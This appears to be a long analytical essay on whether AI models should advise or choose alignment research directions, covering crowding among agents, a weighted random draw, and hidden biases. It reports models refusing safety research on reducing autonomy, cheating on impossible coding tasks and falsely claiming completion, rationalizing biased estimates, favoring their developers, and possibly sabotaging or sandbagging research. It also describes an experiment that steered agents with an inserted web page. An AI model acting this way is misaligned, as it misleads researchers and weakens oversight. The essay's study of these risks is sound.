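Agents built on the same model share the same training, and they often receive the same instructions and find the same papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows how much the instructions affect the choice of topic. When they listed "problems of the AI era" as welcome, 9 of the 16 candidate studies from Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 of the 11 from GPT-6 concerned AI or tools for it. When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, 31 of Opus 5.5's 37 candidates over two runs were about language models or research practice. When they instead named researchers and practitioners in the field, a GPT-6.1 model wrote 11 candidates about computer systems and none about language models or research practice, down from four in its previous run.

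Each wording of the prompt produced a cluster of similar suggestions, and a small edit to the wording could shift that cluster. Two people who ask in different words may therefore get quite different suggestions. But a thousand agents that start from one company's standard instructions will probably choose similar projects.

*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that improved a language model by training it further. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public dataset as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison of it with another dataset. They had 447 datasets available, looked at 43 and used 27. The agents could read one another's files, so some of this agreement may be copying, but the team's later attempts to diversify also failed. *Athanor* cites Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) for the same tendency, in which agents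 that share a model, a scaffold and a context all make the same decision.

Different starting points may not keep agents apart for long. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas in a test on resisting jailbreaks, because the agents' ideas converged during the search. They tracked this by sorting every proposed method into one of eight families and measuring how evenly the agents used them over time. All the agents could read the same leaderboard, so it was reasonable for them to move towards whatever scored well. A shared leaderboard would be a weaker reason to converge on a research question whose importance nobody can score.

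### Choosing by weighted draw

Averroes Labs recommends the following procedure to an agent whose instructions are as broad as "do useful AI safety research":

1. Divide the field into 5 to 10 distinct options and write down two or three example projects for each.
2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, judging by the example projects and not by how important the area sounds. Don't lower a weight because the area seems crowded.
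3. Draw one option with a real random number generator, so that an option with twice the weight is twice as likely to come up.
4. Divide the chosen option into narrower ones and repeat, until the draw lands on a single question that a first experiment could test.
5. Work on that project.

The draw has to run in code because models are unreliable at choosing at random without it. Agents that reason from the same inputs can arrive at the same "random" answer, which is the subject of *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026).

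Most of the spread between agents comes from repeating the draw. Suppose every agent writes the same three options with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two agents then have a 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 chance of drawing the same option. The chance that they match in all three of three such rounds is 0.38³, or about 5.5%, which corresponds to an effective number of 18. With eight equally weighted options in each round, the effective number after three rounds is 8³ = 512. Real agents also write somewhat different lists, which spreads them further.

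Agents that listed options and then took their favorite, instead of drawing one, were not clearly more spread out across projects than agents with no help. Making a list leads an agent to consider more projects, but it doesn't change which one the agent likes best, and other copies of the model probably like the same one. A human team faces this problem if it asks a model for a dozen projects and then works on whichever one the model ranks first. If the team uses its own judgment to choose, its members' different backgrounds provide some of the spread.

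Averroes Labs doesn't recommend the draw for an agent that already has a specific question or gets its direction from a person. Following the person's choice preserves some of the variety among people.

### What the draw costs

A random draw will sometimes pick a project that the agent considers worse than its favorite. Averroes Labs could not measure this loss, but believes it is usually worth accepting in a field with many agents.

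The loss in quality depends on how good the agent's judgment is. The earlier calculation for a team choosing among ten proposals gives a rough estimate, under the same assumptions. The figures are average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

| How the team chooses among ten proposals | Judge with 60% pairwise accuracy | Judge with 77% pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top-scored proposal | 0.48 | 1.15 |
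| Draws evenly from the three top-scored | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Draws evenly from all ten | 0 | 0 |

With the weaker judge, drawing from the top three instead of taking the favorite yields a project that is 0.15 standard deviations worse on average. The loss is small because a weak judge's favorite isn't much better than its second or third choice. With the better judge the loss is 0.35 standard deviations, so the draw is worthwhile only if enough other researchers would otherwise choose the same project.

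The best model on TASTE scored 60% on comparisons that researchers found fairly easy, so the left column is probably closer to how well models choose between safety projects today. If their judgment improves, the draw will have a larger downside. Crowding may also get worse, because accurate judges agree with one another more often.

An agent that draws evenly from all its options makes no use of its judgment about them. The weights in the Averroes method are meant to prevent this, but they only help if they are uneven. An agent that gives its options nearly equal weights out of caution will get results close to those in the bottom row.

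### When many teams should work on one thing

Assigning teams to projects at random is a bad idea if one direction is far better than the rest. In the example with ten teams, suppose project B were worth 0.2 units instead of 8. A tenth team on A would still add about 0.12 units, because there is a small chance that the other nine all fail. A first team on B would add only 0.06, so all ten should work on A.

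Concentration can also be right when the projects are almost equally valuable but very hard. If B is worth 8 units again and each team's chance of success falls from 30% to 2%, ten teams on A produce 1.83 units on average, while five on each project produce 1.73. Two teams rarely both succeed at something this hard, so little effort is wasted on duplicate successes. Much of alignment research may be like this, and a field that spread its researchers thinly over hundreds of hard problems might solve none of them.

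This argument assumes the teams' attempts are independent. If all ten got their approach from the same model, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, their work would count as only one attempt per problem, worth 0.2 units if everyone works on A and 0.36 if they split. Sending many teams to one problem therefore makes more sense when they use different approaches.

Tang and Yang found that models mostly kept the question and changed the method, but this doesn't show that models give different researchers different projects. Tang and Yang counted a method as new if it was missing from the five starting papers, so a hundred teams could all receive the same method and it would still count as new each time.

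Whether agreement among agents is good evidence that a direction is best depends on how they reached it. The four agents in *Athanor* agreed on a dataset within an hour without testing the alternatives, so their agreement was hardly better evidence than one agent's opinion. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which sixteen agents searching for materials that store methane took different routes and repeatedly arrived at the same set of leading candidates. In an independent calculation on 2,344 structures, the nine with the highest estimates were all materials the agents had reported. Even so, the study distinguishes varied routes from independent evidence, because agents that work from the same data would all inherit any error in it.

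Some crowding is deliberate. A surprising safety result needs replication, and an important one may need several teams to test it on different models. In these cases, the teams know about one another and can divide the work. Agents that independently pick the same project duplicate work without this coordination.

### Ways for people to spread out

Human researchers rarely need to choose projects at random, because they can ask what others are working on. With a shared list of projects under way, a team could choose the best project that nobody else has started, which is better than a random choice as long as the list is up to date. The list would be incomplete, though, because companies keep some projects secret and some plans are still half-formed.

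Changing how people use the model is easier. Terwiesch and Meincke recommend varying the prompts, breaking the task into steps, starting from human ideas and asking as many as five models. In Tang and Yang's data, switching models seems to help only somewhat. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between 0.554 for AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, which may limit the benefit. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving the model different characters to play.

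The case for starting from human ideas is clearer, because they add something that other users' conversations don't contain. Many scientists already do this when they refine a specific question. The risk is greater at the exploratory stage, when a person might start from a few recent papers, as Tang and Yang's agents did, and let the model propose the rest.

An advisor that flatters researchers by agreeing with whatever each already favors will leave the group's choices about as varied as before, because its users favor different projects. Training the model to give everyone its own frank opinion would make its advice more honest but could increase crowding. A company could limit this by having the model list several good projects and indicate when the choice between them is close, so that researchers with different preferences make the final choice.

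The invented team could write down its own candidates before opening a chat, then add the model's dozen. If the detector is among both sets, the team has learned little about whether it is the best project, but has some reason to suspect that other teams are getting the same suggestion. The team could check this better by emailing the two or three groups most likely to be building a detector than by prompting the model again.

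## Could an AI advisor steer the field without anyone noticing?

Teams can discover crowding by comparing notes, but they would find it harder to notice an advisor that slightly favored one kind of alignment research, because each team would see only a sensible project and sensible reasons for it.

Every useful advisor influences what people do. Steering is influence on a researcher's choice that does not work through reasons the researcher would accept on inspection. Suppose a model recommends that the invented team start with planted secrets because the team will know the right answer in advance. The team can check that reason and decide how much it matters. But if the model actually ranked the project first because the model's developer publishes a lot of work of that kind, it is steering the team. The reason it gave is still true, but that reason didn't produce the ranking, and the model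 could have found an equally true one for another project. Steering doesn't require bad intent, and it can lead to a good project.

A lean of this kind could come from a model's training, from text it reads on the web, or from aims of its own.

### Leans from training

The clearest evidence comes from questions unrelated to research. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those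 from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one run, an estimate below 40 million favored the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, wrote that 48 million was its honest answer regardless of the framing, and then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Anyone who trusted its stated reasoning would have believed the estimate was unbiased.

The bet is artificial, and some of the effect may be sycophancy, since the user presumably prefers the good cause. But advice on alignment research could go wrong in the same way. A model that rates one project as better for the world might also give it a higher chance of success, and the team would see the estimate without knowing it had been raised.

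Betley and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, on career advice. A user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work at another company, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of moving when Anthropic had made the offer. A user could check the citations, find them all accurate, and still get a slanted picture, because the model was biased both in which papers it included and in how it interpreted them. A model that surveys the literature for a research team makes the same kinds of choices.

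Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time.

Across several tests, Claude models slightly favored Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias except in one grading task, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they warn against using these results to rank the companies.

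Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found favoritism in models from more companies. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favorable each answer was. On their scale, 0 means a model treats its own company like any other, and 1 means it is entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear favoritism. At each of the four companies whose models showed favoritism, the newest model showed the least. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

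The scores don't show what causes the favoritism. A company might train it in on purpose, or by accident, for example by including employees' praise of the company in the training data. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests another cause. When instructions gave a model a new identity, the model preferred the company associated with that identity, even a fictitious one. If this carries over to advice, a business that builds a research advisor on another company's model could use one line of instructions to change which company it favors.

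None of these studies asked models to choose between research agendas. A model that protects its developer's reputation may have no preference for its developer's favorite kind of research. Betley and colleagues leave research advice to future work, but mention the more mundane possibility that models favor experiments they can easily implement without errors. Such a preference would push alignment researchers towards problems with quick, clear results, even if the model had no loyalty to anyone.

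Averroes Labs recommends a random draw to reduce crowding, but this removes only part of an AI advisor's bias. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of leisure activities purely at random. How often GPT-5.5 picked an activity still had a correlation of 0.82 with how much it had said it liked that activity. Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided which activity a given time stood for after seeing the time. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14. Even with a fair draw, an agent's preferences can still affect the result if it lists the options and sets their weights.

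### Text on the web

Averroes Labs also used its letter recommending the draw in an experiment on influencing agents. As Fantl describes, the lab ran about 5,300 agents, built on six Claude and GPT models, and asked them to find a research direction. It inserted a link to the letter into their search results. The lab tried about 50 versions of the letter and tracked whether agents opened the page and followed the method.

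| Change | Followed the method before | Followed the method after |
|---|---|---|
| New title (GPT-6 Astra agents) | 4 of 20 | 15 of 16 |
| Added a request to pass the letter on to colleagues (Opus agents) | 56 of 105 | 29 of 105 |
| Told agents to look for advice for AI agents, not research advice in general (OpenAI agents) | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Added a link to the letter in the lab's study of crowding, which recommends the same method | 1 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

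The old title told agents without a topic to use code to pick a project at random. The new one offered help with picking a good project when many agents are choosing at once, which is closer to what the agents had searched for. The letter's argument was the same under both titles. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even after allowing for the 50 versions.

Agents skipped the letter when the title or opening line was an order to run the method, and OpenAI agents often objected that a web page has no authority over their task. This resistance protects against crude manipulation, but much less against a page that looks like an honest answer to the agent's question.

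The task also mattered. OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened the letter (0 of 221). Opus agents usually opened it, but only 18 of 70 followed the method. The invented team already had a topic, and would therefore face less risk from such a page than an agent told to "do useful AI safety research". But a literature review exposes an agent to other texts, and the experiment did not test whether a slanted survey article could change the agent's choice.

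Whether the letter itself steers anyone is debatable. It states its reasons and invites agents to weigh them against their task, and a researcher who read it might well agree. But the researcher may see only the chosen project and never learn that a web page changed how the agent chose it. Someone with a favorite research agenda could use the same trial and error to promote it, and would have less reason than Averroes Labs to publish the results.

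The experiment is good evidence that one page can change how agents choose if they see it. It is weak evidence about the open web, because the lab placed the link itself and skipped the hard part of getting a page into real search results. The letter also promotes a way of choosing rather than a particular agenda, so agents may have resisted it less than a page that favored one. Fantl notes that future models may be trained on the letter, in which case its advice could become a tendency learned in training.

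### Aims of the model's own

A more serious possibility is that a model gives bad advice on purpose, for instance to keep researchers away from work that would expose or constrain it. In an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic cited altering safety research results as one way a model with wide access could raise the risk of later harm.

Tests have found little sign of this so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models from 2025 as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. They caution that a model might hold back in a test and act only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though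 some have shown signs of covertly underperforming.

Two of the models that Souly and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce models' autonomy. A refusal is at least visible, so the researcher can object or use another model. But some researchers will find it easier to switch to a project the model will help with. If enough of them do, open refusals could also change what the field studies.

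Agents can also favor a project by trying harder at it. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked agents to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The three models they tested tended to persist longer for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62. If the same tendency affected research, an agent running small trials of two directions might give up sooner on the one it liked less, and the team would conclude that this direction didn't work. Betley and colleagues also checked whether models' values led them to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, but did not find this effect.

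Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the period to July 15. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, lists the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considered, including holding back effort across safety research and undermining particular safety projects.

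thezvi agrees that people would probably catch deliberate holding back over time, but is less confident that they would catch a model that lacks motivation, which thezvi thinks already happens to some extent. thezvi also considers the effect unlikely to be a serious problem yet. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophes, so it is little guide to whether a model's everyday advice leans mildly towards one agenda.

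### Whether people notice

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) helps explain how this happens, using interviews with 19 people who had written with an AI assistant and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading the assistant's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing and took time from coming up with ideas. The writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text.

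In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-written version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some were probably right, since a model may express a person's view more clearly than the person can. But people who feel that a text expresses their view may not be able to tell whether it clarified the view or changed it.

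Researchers who choose from a model's list work much like Bhat's writers. The invented team felt in control because it rejected nine of the twelve projects, but the model had already selected those twelve. The comparison has limits, because writing a short post about social media has lower stakes than choosing a project that will take six months. Researchers also know the subject and discuss their plans with colleagues, which gives them more chances to notice a slanted list.

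### How much a small lean could do

A bias in a model's rankings would be hard to notice. For example, an advisor might score ten equally good proposals, five from each of two research agendas. Each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the advisor adds 0.3 to the score of every proposal from the agenda it favors.

The highest of five such errors averages 1.16, with a standard deviation of 0.67. The gap between the two agendas' top scores therefore averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. The favored agenda comes first if the gap is positive, which has about a 62% chance of happening. The table shows how this chance changes with the assumptions.

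| Situation | Favored agenda comes first |
|---|---|
| No lean | 50% |
| Lean of 0.3 | 62% |
| Lean of 0.3, with half as much random error | 74% |
| No lean in the scores, but seven of the ten proposals come from the favored agenda | 70% |
| Lean of 0.3, but the other agenda's proposals are better by 0.3 | 50% |

When the proposals are equally good, a more consistent advisor makes the problem worse because less random error hides the lean. A lopsided list has a larger effect than the lean in scores, and checking the scores would not reveal it. In the last row, the two agendas come first equally often, so the advisor looks fair while hiding one agenda's real advantage.

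Detecting the 62% takes many choices. For an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50% with the usual 5% significance test, the number needed is

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.62 × 0.38)) / 0.12)² ≈ 130

A team that asks for such a ranking twice a year would need 65 years to collect enough cases. A hundred teams could do it within a year by pooling their records, but they would also have to know that the proposals were equally good. Otherwise, the advisor might have favored an agenda because its ideas were better, and the counts alone couldn't rule that out.

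### Human mentors and funders steer too

A skeptic might answer that people already steer the field this way. Mentors recommend the topics they work on themselves, and funders decide which research gets done. Many of them probably favor some topics by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and nobody detects that by counting either.

The comparison is fair for a single researcher, but it changes when one model advises a large part of the field. Suppose 200 mentors each advise five teams, and each mentor has a lean of 0.3 towards one of two agendas and is equally likely to favor either. Their leans would largely cancel out, and each agenda would get between about 465 and 535 of the 1,000 teams in 95% of cases. If one model with the same lean advised all 1,000, about 620 would end up on the agenda it favors. Finke and Casper make the same point about bias in general, that people have diverse biases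 while every copy of a model has the same ones.

The skeptic can reply that mentors' leanings aren't independent. Many alignment researchers come from the same few organizations and read the same forums. If all 200 mentors favored the same agenda, they would also send about 620 teams to it. A large funder is even more like the model, because it influences many researchers at once, and they can't ignore its money as easily as advice.

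But a funder usually announces its priorities, and applicants know who is paying. People can argue with a published priority or look for money elsewhere. A model's bias may be undocumented, and it can change with the next version. On the other hand, a model is easier to test. Betley and colleagues could ask the same question many times with only the company's name changed, which nobody can do with a mentor. If a developer finds a bias and manages to remove it, that corrects the advice for every user at once.

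The size of the shift depends on how many teams follow the advice. If only a quarter of the 1,000 teams adopt the model's top choice and the rest divide evenly, the lean moves about 30 teams instead of 120. A model that gives a second opinion on a team's own list is much like one more mentor. If the same model writes the list, scores it and runs the first trials, its lean can affect the result at three points, and the team may have no independent opinion to compare it with.

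## How much of the choice should be left to AI?

Even an unbiased model could misdirect safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research by AI agents can badly mislead people even when no agent is trying to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents does much of the safety research on the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. Before a new generation goes into use, somebody has to combine all the research into one estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The plan could fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation and everybody knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both failures aside and focus on research that looks convincing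 and supports a reassuring estimate but is wrong.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Safety research includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly in a systematic way. One is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one.
2. Agents that learn from people's judgments on such tasks learn to produce work that people approve of, including where people are mistaken.
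3. The errors left in the agents' work are therefore mostly the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.
4. Other sciences usually correct such errors through later experiments. In alignment, a company could put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Agents make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read the name. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and they may come to rely on arguments that no human can follow.

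Agents that share their training also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

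### Does the argument apply to choosing a direction?

Bowkis and colleagues mention steering a body of research as another task of this kind. It includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They don't analyze this case in detail, and some steps of the argument apply to it better than others.

There is fair evidence that people judge research ideas badly. Researchers working alone to rate safety proposals agreed barely more often than chance, but this shows only that their judgments are noisy, and the argument depends on people making the same errors. The experiment in which researchers carried out each other's ideas comes closer to showing this, because reviewers as a group had overrated the AI-generated ideas before anyone tried them. An advisor trained on those first reviews would have learned to propose ideas that do worse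 in practice than reviewers expect.

The claim that mistakes go uncorrected is weaker here. A team that chooses a poor direction usually loses months of work and can then change course, as the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. But people can only correct choices that somebody has tried. If an advisor never suggests a promising direction, no failed experiment will show that it was missed.

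The choice of directions also affects how far people can trust the final safety estimate. If an advisor sends ten teams to methods that rest on the same assumption, they will produce the ten papers in the example above. Even if each team chose sensibly, no later analysis could make their results independent evidence.

Most of the current evidence that agents produce misleading work comes from tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught these errors because the tasks were impossible by design. The argument depends on whether agents make as many errors on tasks that nobody can check, which is inherently very hard to measure.

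Developers could try two remedies, but both are incomplete. The first is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an advisor that learns to predict the results of experiments might also become better at choosing research directions, but somebody would have to judge its choices to find out. The second is to split a hard judgment into easier parts, perhaps with two AIs arguing over the disputed ones. Some parts would still require judgment, and existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

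### Work with a number to raise, and work without one

A more hopeful view starts from how much alignment research people can already check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by the means available for evaluating it:

- "Number go up" work succeeds if a measure improves, such as how often a model flatters its users.
- Normal science also involves interpretation, but people can test ideas against experiments or check them with mathematics.
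- In conceptual research, people can only think about the question and argue. Philosophy, long-range forecasting and overall safety strategy are examples.

Carlsmith classes research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because people could check it with mathematics and experiments. On this view, much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Their record in philosophy and forecasting is much weaker, and disagreements there can last for generations.

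Choosing the next experiment is part of normal science, but Carlsmith treats prioritizing between empirical projects as something conceptual research helps with.

Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers catch them. This order seems sensible, but planted mistakes may be easier to find than mistakes everyone shares. Somebody also has to choose the empirical projects in the meantime, which is the kind of decision the plan postpones. Bowkis and colleagues add that experiments that seem routine contain many small judgments, such as which behaviors to look for and how to read an ambiguous result.

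Carlsmith's reason for delegating to AI is that safety research may otherwise take too long. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research depends on a few slow humans, the humans may not finish before somebody builds a system they can't control. Anyone who accepts this premise has to compare an imperfect AI advisor with a human decision that comes too late. Human supervisors can also spend weeks checking good work, or ignore a good suggestion because they don't understand it.

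Even if an AI did every part of alignment research as well as the best human experts, people could still supervise it by reading its results and stepping in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good.

### Three types of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) uses slightly different categories and says where people should focus their effort as automation proceeds.

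| Type of work | What it includes | What follows for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments once the aim is clear | AI companies are likely to automate it anyway, so people should work on what complements it, such as better measures |
| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it | Probably worth speeding up, but difficult, because no reliable signal shows progress, and somewhat dangerous |
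| Direct alignment work | Making a particular model more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data | People should design ways for AI to help, including ways for a model to take part in its own alignment |

The most useful distinction in Cotton-Barratt's scheme is between running an experiment, which is empirical work, and designing its measure, which is conceptual. Researchers usually do both together, and designing the measure is often the hardest part. The agents that outperformed 28 safety researchers at training faults out of a model only had to do the empirical part, because people had picked the faults and the benchmarks.

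Direct alignment work carries a different risk. A model that helps to align itself can put its full ability into the task, but it must already care about being aligned, at least enough to be honest with itself. If people wrongly believe that it does, its efforts could take it further from what they want.

### Which directions suit AI labor?

Companies may soon have far more AI labor than human researchers, and will have to decide which directions get it. One proposal on the Alignment Forum compares directions on five points:

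- how easily work can look like progress without being progress;
- how much of it many agents can do at the same time;
- how easily it splits into short tasks;
- how quickly it would help to align superintelligent AI;
- how easily AI companies can see its value, since they will probably control most of the labor.

The warning about false progress comes from interpretability. A few years ago, a method that explained perhaps 40% to 60% of some behavior could yield an interesting paper, even though the part that matters for safety may lie in the last percent. Every claim in such a paper could be true. The field changed course partly because other researchers objected, but thousands of AI agents could produce such papers much faster than anyone could object to them.

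The planted-secrets project does well on most of these points. Many agents can work on it at once, each trial is short, and a company can easily see why it would want better audits. Only one of the five points reflects the doubt about how realistic planted secrets are, so anyone who just added up the points would probably hand this project over.

The criteria are more useful for deciding how to do a project than whether it matters. A direction is convenient if it is easy to split up, quick to run and attractive to a company. Judging how quickly it would help with superintelligence requires a kind of forecast that people and models both make badly. If the field gave its AI labor to the convenient directions, they would look steadily more productive, and theoretical problems that researchers must solve one step at a time would fall further behind, however important they were.

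### Would better reasoning make a safer advisor?

If choosing a research direction is largely conceptual work, developers could try to make models better at reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. In November 2026, people in AI safety disagreed publicly about whether developers should do this.

MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* outlines the case for trying to improve AI's work and advice. Oesterheld argues that AI will soon do most important work and will advise people on urgent matters, including alignment, where early choices shape what is possible later. Companies already train the skills that sell, such as coding, and many of those skills also add to the danger. He therefore wants to improve abilities that do more good than harm.

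williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that this would backfire. Present models are already somewhat misaligned, and what keeps their misalignment from turning into scheming is, to a large extent, the weakness that the other side wants to fix. Better conceptual reasoning would bring coherently misaligned agents sooner, and at a lower level of other abilities. People would then get less useful work out of AI on narrower tasks before the danger arrived.

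The supporters, as williawa quotes them, already regard scheming as a more important downside than faster AI progress, but they expect better reasoning "to accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming." Both sides therefore agree that better reasoning would accelerate both safety and scheming. They disagree about which effect is larger, and neither has a measurement that would settle it. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes elements of scheming in recent models that are not yet coherent enough to count as actual scheming. This fits williawa's account of current models, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would make those elements coherent. Better reasoning might also help a model reject a bad argument for deceiving people.

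Other critics think that models' poor judgment on messy questions also slows research on making AI more capable, so improving it would speed up that research and leave less time for slow work such as negotiating a pause. They point to the discovery that models do better when told to think step by step, which looked like a harmless prompting trick but helped lead to today's reasoning models. They also doubt that a lack of skill is what keeps people from delegating alignment research to models, since nobody should delegate it to a model they can't trust, however skilled it is.

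A supporter replied that narrow improvements are possible. Someone could teach a model to speak a rare language much better without improving it at anything else, and could likewise record philosophers' discussions to use as training data. Companies already train models so heavily on research skills that a small outside project would hardly change their pace.

The critics' arguments are hard to reconcile. williawa holds that conceptual reasoning is almost independent of a model's overall ability. If so, developers could improve it without speeding up everything else, as the supporters claim, and the remaining question is how much it adds to scheming. If the other critics are right that it can't be separated from general ability, ordinary progress will improve it anyway, and holding back will only delay whatever danger it brings.

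An AI that reasons better could find a research direction that nobody had thought of, but it could also write a more persuasive case for a bad one. The harm from that would depend on what the reader can still decide.

### One choice under three arrangements

Suppose the invented team gets its dozen projects from a model, and the advice has three flaws. The list leaves out a project better than any of the twelve, which would study whether training teaches models to stop writing down their suspicions. The model ranks a good project on how hard a problem models can solve without writing anything down ninth. It also ranks the detector first, although faulty labels will make the detector look more accurate than it is.

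| What could go wrong | Model lists, person chooses | Model ranks, person can veto | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best project is missing | Nobody considers it | Nobody considers it | Nobody considers it |
| A good project is in ninth place | The person can still pick it | It comes up only after eight vetoes | The model passes it over |
| The detector has faulty labels | It goes ahead if it appeals to the person and they miss the fault | It goes ahead unless the person spots the fault | It goes ahead unless the model spots the fault |
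| The person favors a familiar project over a better one | The team does the familiar project | The person can only block the better one | The preference has no effect |

Giving the model more control makes only the person's own errors less harmful. This is an advantage because scientists tend to prefer ideas that resemble their own work. None of the three arrangements prevents a project from being overlooked, and the person can avoid that error only by bringing in ideas from elsewhere.

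A veto also demands more of the person than it seems to. They see one project at the top of the list and need a reason to reject it. If its only fault is that the ninth project is better, they won't find that out unless they compare the projects, as they would have to when choosing from an unranked list.

The earlier calculation for ten proposals gives a rough idea of how well each arrangement works. It again assumes that the model's pairwise accuracy is 60%, and also that the person's errors are independent of the model's. With a veto, the person goes down the model's ranking and takes the first project that doesn't seem below average. The figures show the average true quality of the chosen project, in standard deviations above the mean.

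| Arrangement | Person with 60% accuracy | Person with 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists, person chooses | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Model ranks, person can veto | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model chooses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the person judges no better than the model, a veto works slightly better than leaving the choice to either one, because a project has to pass two separate judgments. If the person judges much better, the veto wastes much of that skill, because the person stops at the first acceptable project and never sees the best one. The 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed their choices, so a person deciding alone may be closer to the left column.

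The veto's advantage in that column depends on the person's errors being independent of the model's, an assumption that the argument by Bowkis and colleagues challenges. If the model has learned to propose what people approve of, the projects it wrongly ranks first will be the ones the person is least likely to reject. A person who chooses from the model's list has the same problem, but can at least compare the appealing project with eleven others.

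A team can drift from one arrangement to another without deciding to. A person who reads one ranking a month can think about it, but a person who receives fifty a week will start approving whatever is at the top, which leaves the choice to the model. The team could let the model choose freely among trials that take a few days, because a bad pick wastes little time and soon shows up in the results. It could keep decisions about six-month projects few enough for people to debate each one.

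## How can the quality of the advice be measured?

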